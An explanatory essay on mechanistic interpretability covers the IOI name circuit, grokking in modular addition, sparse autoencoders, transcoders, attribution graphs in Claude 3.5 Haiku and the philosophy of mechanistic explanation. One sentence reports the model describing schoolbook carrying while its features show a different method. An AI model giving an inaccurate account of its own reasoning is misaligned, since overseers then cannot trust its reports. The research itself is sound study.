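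When the researchers traced paths to the output scores, three heads near the end of the network, the name movers, stood out. They attended mostly to "Mary", but this did not prove that they copied her name. To check, the researchers passed the model's internal representations of various names through the weights of these heads alone. Each head put the right name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

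The researchers next asked why the name movers attended to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths leading into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered, which they called S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Further experiments separated two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for its position in the sentence. The position signal had the larger effect.

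The heads that supply the position signal were one step further back. Patching in a different position from these heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So the model finds "Mary" largely by avoiding a position in the sentence, a detail that the three-step procedure leaves out.

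When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads took over the name movers' function, and half of these had already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favors networks that can work without them.

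### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, the researchers had to test the circuit as a whole as well as show that each head in it mattered. To do this, they knocked out every other head. They replaced each removed head's activity with its average over the three-name sentences, because setting it to zero had given noisy results. Let F(C) be the average logit difference of a circuit C run in this way, and F(M) that of the whole model M.

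*Faithfulness* requires the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, or 87% of the model's performance.

Researchers often put patching results on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Here "clean" is the result on the original input, "corrupt" is the result on an altered input, and "patched" is the result after a swap. Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean sentence and 0.4 on the corrupt one. If running the corrupt sentence with one head's clean activity gives 2.8, the score is (2.8 − 0.4) / (3.6 − 0.4) = 0.75, so the head restores three quarters of the lost difference. (The 87% above is a simpler ratio, 3.10 / 3.56, which matches this formula if the corrupt value is zero.)

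The exclusive-or network from earlier shows why 0.75 can't be read as the head's share of the work. Take (1, 1) as the clean input, with output 0, and (0, 1) as the corrupt one, with output 1. Restoring the clean value of h2 gives an output of −1 and a score of 2. Restoring h1 gives an output of 2 and a score of −1. Restoring both gives a score of 1. The two neurons have opposite effects on the output and the computation needs both, so their scores can't be read as 200% and −100% of the work.

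*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough, one alone would be perfectly faithful, but an account of only that one would miss half of the mechanism. The test for completeness knocks out the same set of heads K in both the circuit C and the model M, and requires that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small for every possible K. If C is only the first of the two parallel circuits, it fails this test, because knocking out all its heads leaves nothing of C while M still works perfectly.

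Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. When the researchers chose sets at random, or removed one group at a time, the gaps were small. But when they searched for the sets with the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

*Minimality* requires the circuit to contain nothing unnecessary. For every head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v and K together gives a noticeably different result from removing K alone. K is needed because removing a backup head may have little effect until the heads it replaces are gone. Every head in the circuit met this criterion, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

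The researchers also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, so anyone who looked at faithfulness alone might have preferred it. But random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

The researchers also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model did so only 0.4% of the time. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the heads behaved on the new sentences.

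The circuit has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task, partly because new findings can be checked against the known heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 could describe the circuit, though the model wrongly credited Anthropic with the discovery. The circuit is now too familiar to be a good test of whether an AI system can discover one for itself. The gap of 3.09 is also a good reason to think that the account is incomplete, and the circuit's popularity is not evidence to the contrary.

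### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave a much more complete answer for a much smaller problem. They trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 70 + 60 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

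The network had learned a method that resembles reading a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and nobody needs to subtract 12, because the hand passes the top and keeps going. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions.

The network first maps each number to a point on a circle. It represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), the coordinates of the point at angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. It represents b the same way.

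Next it combines the two rotations, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

These are the coordinates of a point that has turned through both angles. If a + b is 113 or more, subtracting 113 changes the angle by 2πk, or k full turns, and leaves the point where it was, so finding the remainder requires no separate step.

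Finally, the network needs a score for every possible answer c. It gets one from a third identity:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

For each c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are constants, so the output weights can contain them and this step is a weighted sum. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One value of k would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 differs by 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle, and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For the answer that is off by 8, the five cosines are roughly 1.00, −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights they total 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

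Nanda and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in the weights first. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, but a list with no pattern needs many of them. The weights that encode the input numbers needed only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used only five of these. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their size left over.

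The evidence for the middle step came from the network's activations. The output weights read ten directions in the layer of neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The researchers measured the activity along each direction and found that a multiple of cos(ω(a + b)) or sin(ω(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of its variation. The identities also require products such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb), and a formula made of such products at a single frequency approximated the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons well.

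The researchers then ran ablations and recorded how each one changed the network's *loss* (a measure of its error). Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much higher. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

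The account also explained grokking. By tracking the five frequencies through training, the researchers found that the network first memorised answers, then gradually built the rotation algorithm over about 8,000 passes, and then shed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped in that last phase, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the gradual change that caused the jump.

Later researchers have largely accepted this account and built on it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the algorithm as one of two competing circuits, alongside one that memorises. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that adds numbers presented as pictures. This is some support for universality. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract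 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, even for modular addition. An account of one trained network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers.

### Why philosophers count this as mechanistic explanation

Kästner and Crook argue that circuit researchers look for mechanisms the way biologists do. They divide a capacity into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). The hand-made curve detector is an example of recomposition. Wang and colleagues divided their task into finding, discarding and outputting names, and assigned these functions to groups of heads. Nanda and colleagues came close to recomposition when they replaced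 neurons with formulas.

Circuit accounts differ from methods that show only which parts of an input influenced a decision. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a "phone" label on it. Highlighting the label doesn't explain why CLIP makes this mistake. Researchers could explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names.

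Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, finds a counterpart in image networks for each part of Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism. The entities are neurons, filters and circuits. Their activities include taking weighted sums and setting negative values to zero. Loading the weights and an image sets up the process, which ends when the network outputs a probability for each category.

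Rabiza assumes, without much argument, that artificial neurons are abstractions of parts of the physical hardware. One might object that an artificial neuron is only a number in a program, not a thing like a cell. The assumption is generous, since the same network can run on many different chips, but it seems harmless because engineers keep differences between chips from affecting a program.

Neither account requires the explanation to go down to every parameter. Rabiza thinks an explanation can stop at components that the people asking for it find unproblematic. Kästner and Crook argue that models with billions of parameters are not too complex to explain in this way, because patterns recur within a network, which greatly reduces the work. They also consider the objection that biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of trying, and reply that researchers know every weight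 of an artificial network and can perform any experiment they like on it.

These arguments establish that circuit research looks for mechanisms. Whether a particular circuit is a good mechanistic explanation depends on the evidence for it.

### How the two accounts meet the five requirements

There is good evidence that the components in both accounts are real. The name movers stood out in path patching, in their attention patterns and in tests of their weights. The five frequencies appear in the weights, the activations and the ablation results. Most of the individual neurons also keep to a single frequency, which leaves less room for redescribing the network in terms of arbitrary combinations of neurons. The backup heads are harder to classify because they meet Craver's condition that a component exist under normal conditions, but their role as replacements appears only after an intervention.

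Backup heads also complicate the requirement that interventions should confirm each part's role. Deleting the name movers should have ruined the model's performance, but it had little effect. The researchers could explain this afterwards but had not predicted it. The gap of 3.09 shows that some combined interventions still have effects that the circuit doesn't predict. In the modular-addition network, by contrast, the interventions did what the algorithm implied.

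Nanda and colleagues trace the organisation of the computation from the input numbers to the output scores, with an equation for each stage. Wang and colleagues trace only the attention heads. They did not study the MLPs, although removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. They also did not work out how the induction heads produce their position signal.

For modular addition, we can translate between levels almost completely, going from an identity to the neurons that compute it and back again. In the name circuit, the three-step procedure corresponds only roughly to groups of heads. The model also has heads that lower the score of the right answer, which we would not expect from the step "discard any name that occurs twice".

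Coverage is the hardest requirement to judge. The name circuit explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in sentences from 15 templates, but not why the model expects a name at all. On average the model gave the correct name a probability of only 49%, so it often gave much of the remaining probability to words that were neither name. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, the researchers found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name.

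The modular-addition account covers every input its network can receive. But that network only does modular addition. The researchers also knew exactly which function it computed before they looked inside, whereas nobody has an exact definition of remembering or planning.

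## Circuits in large language models

Most neurons in the modular-addition network used only one frequency, so Nanda and colleagues could describe them one at a time. Large language models are less orderly. Researchers can study whole attention heads, as Wang and colleagues did, but a head that copies names in one sentence may do something unrelated in another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for wanting smaller parts. Neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, which researchers usually attribute to superposition.

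### How two neurons can carry three features

Suppose a network has to represent three features with two neurons, whose activities can be negative. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activities by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU. When only A is present, the activities are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. When A and B are both present, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer reads A and B at half strength and C at zero. When all three are present, the activities cancel out and all three readings are zero. The scheme therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, which is true of most topics a text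 can cover.

The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own. An activity of 0.5 could mean A at half strength, or A and B together. Setting the neuron to zero erases A but also weakens B and C, so ablating it doesn't isolate one role either. But each direction has one meaning. If large models work like this, researchers need to find the directions without knowing in advance how many there are or what they represent.

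### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The training program adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

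loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The number λ sets the balance between the two. (The columns of W_dec have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise the program could shrink every fᵢ and lengthen the directions to match, which would avoid the penalty without making anything sparser.)

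The two-neuron example shows why this can work. When B is present, describing it in terms of neurons takes two numbers, −0.5 and 0.87, whose sizes add up to 1.37. An autoencoder that has learned the direction B can describe it with one feature at strength 1. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second has a smaller penalty.

The penalty also causes some error even when the autoencoder finds exactly the right features. With the right direction, the loss on this input is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the autoencoder gives B a value of 0.95 and leaves 5% of the activity unexplained.

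The objective doesn't measure what a feature means, so people label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and these labels can be wrong. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the network uses these features, and the features can change from one training run to the next.

### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders identify the features present at a layer, but a circuit also includes the connections between features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why MLPs make these connections hard to trace. A feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. How strongly an earlier feature affects a later one depends on which of those neurons are active, which in turn depends on the rest of the text.

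Their solution is a *transcoder*, which has the same general form as a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the MLP's computation instead of describing the result. One transcoder feature's influence on another through the running total is then the first feature's activation, which depends on the input, multiplied by a fixed weight. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and easy for people to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

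Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went a step further with the *cross-layer transcoder*. Its features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^ℓ stands for the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ, the predicted MLP output at that layer is

ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ)·a¹ + W^(2→ℓ)·a² + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ)·a^ℓ

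The training objective again adds a reconstruction error, summed over layers, to a sparsity penalty. The penalty uses tanh, which levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than to a total of their activations.

The cross-layer design shortens the chains of features that people must follow. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer, but it hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter account is wrong about how the model works.

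### A substitute model and its errors

Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with a trained transcoder to create a *replacement model*. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so it left out the easiest predictions. Errors also accumulate across layers, because errors at one layer affect the input to the next.

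Because this substitute is wrong half the time, Ameisen and colleagues build another for each prompt they study, called the *local replacement model*. They copy the original model's attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the running total. They also add the reconstruction error back to the reconstructed MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes. These corrections appear as *error nodes*. If an MLP adds 1.0 in some direction and the features account for 0.7, an error node supplies the other 0.3.

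The local model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's because the error nodes guarantee it. The match is therefore not evidence for the features, and would occur even if the transcoder had none. A more useful measure is how much of the influence on the output runs through features. On one prompt, a measure of this for complete paths from input to output was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

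An *attribution graph* shows how the features in the local model affect one another and the output. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible next tokens. The strength of each connection is

A(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. For example, connections of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 give a total of 1.0, and the feature becomes active if this total is above its threshold. The sum is exact because the attention patterns are fixed and the transcoder has replaced the MLPs.

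Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. Software removes the least influential nodes, which typically reduces the total number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers manually group those with similar roles.

### Recalling a fact in two steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one study, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

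The graph contained both the two-step route and the direct one. On the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated others that promote saying the name of a capital. Together, these two groups activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the original model had this structure by pushing groups of features below zero in it and measuring the effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

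They also suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features, which they had found using a second prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the two-step account than suppression alone, because damaging a model can produce many different wrong answers, and the account predicts this specific one. Replacing Texas with places that were not US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

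### Planning a rhyme

The second case concerns planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, so it might have written most of the second line before its internal computation began to favour a rhyming word. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this kind of improvisation.

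They found instead that an important part of the circuit was active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped determine the last word. They also affected earlier words by activating features for comparisons that helped produce "like".

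When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, when they added "green" after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

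A fair minimal description of planning is choosing a target and arranging the earlier words to reach it, and the interventions are evidence that Claude does both. They do not show that it plans every poem, however, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

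### How well the interventions support the graphs

The researchers selected both cases from their successes. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and said the share was difficult to quantify precisely.

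Some of the experiments are also easier to pass than they look. A cross-layer feature affects many layers, so researchers had to choose where to intervene. They generally picked the range of layers with the largest effect, and they held the attention patterns fixed. This procedure guarantees that direct effects on features before the end of the chosen range agree with the graph. Effects on the model's actual output are better evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

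Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the actual effect of deleting the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the local substitute and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction). Over more layers the two models diverged considerably, so the graphs are more trustworthy about individual steps than about long chains.

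Addition shows how coarse the predictions can be. To solve 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. The same reasoning predicts 92 if the feature for "ends in 9" is suppressed, but the model answered 91. (When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.)

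Researchers also mislabelled some of the addition features at first. They thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, until they plotted its activity on all 10,000 two-digit problems and saw that it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Nobody can make a similar plot for a feature about Texas or about refusing a request.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is that the graphs don't show why an attention head attended to a token, only what information it moved from that token to another. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out why the head attended to it. Researchers already had that explanation from studying induction heads, which attend to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

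For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active on the text after "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues had to look outside the graph to find three features that seem to mark the correct option.

An attention score is hard to break down in the same way because it is a product of two sums, one over the features at the attending token and one over those at the token it might attend to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so a single score could involve up to about 55,000 pairs of features (235 × 235). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later introduced a method for explaining attention patterns through such interactions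 and included the results in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of attribution-graph research by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. They have effects but no causes in the graph, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

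The graph omits inactive features by default, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but they can add them to the graph only if they already suspect those features matter.

The features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. Researchers can group features by hand to make a graph readable, but the groups then depend partly on their judgement.

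### Getting closer to the weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could show a general circuit. These weights are hard to interpret because millions of features write to and read from the same running total, and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For example, many of the largest weights for a "say a game name" feature had no clear connection with games. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense.

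These are still the weights of a substitute, which researchers can avoid by training a model that is easier to read in the first place. Barez and colleagues include weight-sparse training among such methods. In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI described transformers they had trained on computer code with most of the weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those they got by pruning ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

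One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. People can follow this circuit without transcoders or error nodes.

For a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights has more readable circuits but predicts text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but it was hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and ordinary language models have billions. The results show that a transformer can have readable circuits, but not that existing models do, although there are preliminary results on using sparse models to interpret ordinary ones.

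*Parameter decomposition* splits an ordinary model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. The aim is for each piece to be simple and for only a few to be needed for any one input. If a network computed two unrelated functions with the same neurons, a good decomposition would have one piece for each function, and removing a piece would disable only that function. Because the pieces are the model's own weights, this method would avoid the question of whether a substitute model uses the same mechanism as the original. But the early tests, in 2025, were on small artificial networks whose workings the researchers largely knew beforehand.

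### Circuits in unmodified models

Other researchers still look for circuits among the heads and MLPs of ordinary models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how four models determine whether the next noun should be animate. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for an animate noun such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for an inanimate one such as "storm".

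A search program ranked the connections in each model, and the researchers kept the smallest set that restored 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections, and the other three models needed 7% to 13%. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. But the circuits worked only partially on related tasks, and the researchers had selected sentence pairs that the models already got right, which made up fewer than half of the pairs. Punzo and colleagues established which parts matter, mostly MLPs, but not what each one computes, so by van Bree's standard they found a causal pathway but not yet a mechanism.

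In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) also assign roles. They study the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They gave models up to a dozen sentences, with each complaint followed by "bar" and each compliment by "foo", and then a new sentence to label. The models could not have learned this use of "foo" and "bar" from their training text.

In one account of Qwen3-4B, each label in the prompt becomes a slot in a small memory. The label is the slot's value. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the slot's key, which is the class of the preceding sentence (complaint or compliment). Two more heads represent the class of the new sentence. About 90 "reader" heads then compare this class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Later heads and MLPs convert the result into scores for the possible answers.

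Another signal indicates whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers mostly attend to the prompt's first token and copy nothing useful. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract the readers' bias toward the most recent label.

Two experiments separate the keys from the values. Gao and Gao first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then patched activity from the swapped prompt into the original. The values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. Next they left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. The keys in the same layers accounted for most of that effect, 2.35 out of 2.87 nats. They measure the log probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, so a difference of one nat means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class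 changed the result by only 0.08 nats.

They also built a small transformer by hand from these parts, and it reproduced the main effects. When they trained small transformers from scratch, the signal for repeated labels appeared only if the training data made it a mistake to rely on labels that occurred once. This result goes further than most circuit studies because it helps explain why a model would have that signal.

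### How much behaviour 79 or 189 heads retain

To test the whole circuit, Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. The choice of reference matters a lot, as it did in the exclusive-or network. When the reference values were averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads, so they used values from closely matched prompts. They also made the replacements only at the final position, where the model produces its answer. They therefore took the memory slots as given and tested only how the model reads them.

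In their summary, Gao and Gao report that a set of 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 attention heads retained about 60% of the model's preference for the correct label. In one version of the test, the set retained 49% of the preference with one kind of invented label (0.27 of 0.55 nats) and 59% with another (0.67 of 1.14 nats). Random sets of about the same size retained almost none of it.

The researchers later added 110 heads that they had found using real words as labels. The resulting set of 189 heads showed a stronger preference than the whole model, at 1.44 nats instead of 0.55 for the first kind of label and 2.40 instead of 1.14 for the second. Gao and Gao explain that many of the heads they removed weaken this preference. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

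That conclusion is too generous, because a circuit that more than doubles the model's score is not faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense. For the first kind of label, the faithfulness gap is 0.89 nats with 189 heads and only 0.28 with 79. The larger set contains enough to choose the right label but leaves out part of what makes the model less confident.

The account also has no minimal set of heads. Removing any single reader lowers the result by at most 0.09 nats, but removing 20 together lowers it by 0.74. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head removed from the upper layers changed the result by more than 0.12 nats, but removing 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited output of each head. No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a preference of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

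Limited output is only part of the reason. In another experiment, they removed 17 of 20 readers, which worsened performance by 0.89 nats for one kind of label. When they made the remaining three four times as strong, performance was still 0.46 nats worse, so the other readers must carry information that these three lack. Gao and Gao did not test Wang and colleagues' criterion for minimality, which is weaker than requiring every head to matter on its own.

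Their account therefore explains some steps with named heads and others with what a group of heads does together. Van Bree's standard allows this, since the model of how monkeys judge moving dots also gave roles to groups. But the account would not satisfy someone who wants every component to have its own role.

### What each method explains

The table applies the five requirements from earlier to each method.

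| Method | What it explains | Real components | Roles shown by intervention | Organisation | Translation between levels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The original's activations, in terms of learned features | Partly | Possible, but needs separate experiments | No | No | No |
| Attribution graphs | A substitute fitted to one prompt | Partly | Broadly, for groups of features | Partly, without attention patterns in the 2025 case studies | Partly | One prompt at a time |
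| Weight-sparse transformers | A specially trained model | Yes | Yes, on simple tasks | Yes | Yes, in the best examples | Narrow tasks |
| Parameter decomposition | The original, so far mainly small test networks | Promising | In small networks | Not yet in large models | Not yet in large models | Not yet in large models |
| The in-context-learning circuit | Original models of 3 to 4 billion parameters | Yes, but often as groups | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Choosing between two labels |

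The entry for attribution graphs depends on the interventions. A graph by itself describes only the substitute network, so the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin rests on experiments in that model. Without them, the graph would explain only a different network, which gives the same answer because its error terms guarantee it.

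## The case for explaining cognition above the level of components

Gao and Gao had to assign some of the roles in their circuit to groups of attention heads. John Krakauer and the philosopher David Barack think explanations of cognition should assign roles to groups in this way.

Barack and Krakauer contrast two views of how brains produce cognition. The *Sherringtonian* view, named after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who studied reflexes, explains cognition by neurons and the specific connections between them. Barack and Krakauer defend the *Hopfieldian* view, which explains cognition by representations and the ways they change. It is named after John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network can compute through the activity of all its neurons together.

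### Neurons as second-level explainers

The basic object of a Hopfieldian explanation is a *neural space*. If researchers record from 100 neurons, the neurons' firing rates at any moment define a point in a 100-dimensional space. The point moves as the rates change, but it often stays close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and researchers try to work out what positions on that surface represent. For example, when a monkey plans a reach, the activity in its motor areas follows a path through this space before the arm moves. Similar reaches have similar paths, and the end of the path sets the starting state for a second process that drives the movement.

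Barack and Krakauer accept that neurons produce all this, but they hold that neurons explain cognition only indirectly. A ball breaks a window because of its speed and hardness. The throw explains the ball's speed, but it explains the broken window only indirectly. They call speed a first-level explainer and the throw a second-level one. In their view, neural spaces are the first-level explainers of cognition, and neurons and their wiring are second-level explainers, which account for the spaces.

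The dispute is about more than single neurons versus populations, because a Sherringtonian can accept that populations matter, so long as each neuron has a role that follows from its properties and connections. The earlier model of monkeys judging moving dots is a good test, because it says that neurons in one area add up evidence over time. Many neurons in that area show no such build-up individually, and it appears only when researchers combine their activity. The Sherringtonian has to explain the build-up by the connections between these neurons, whereas for the Hopfieldian the combined pattern already explains the monkey's choice.

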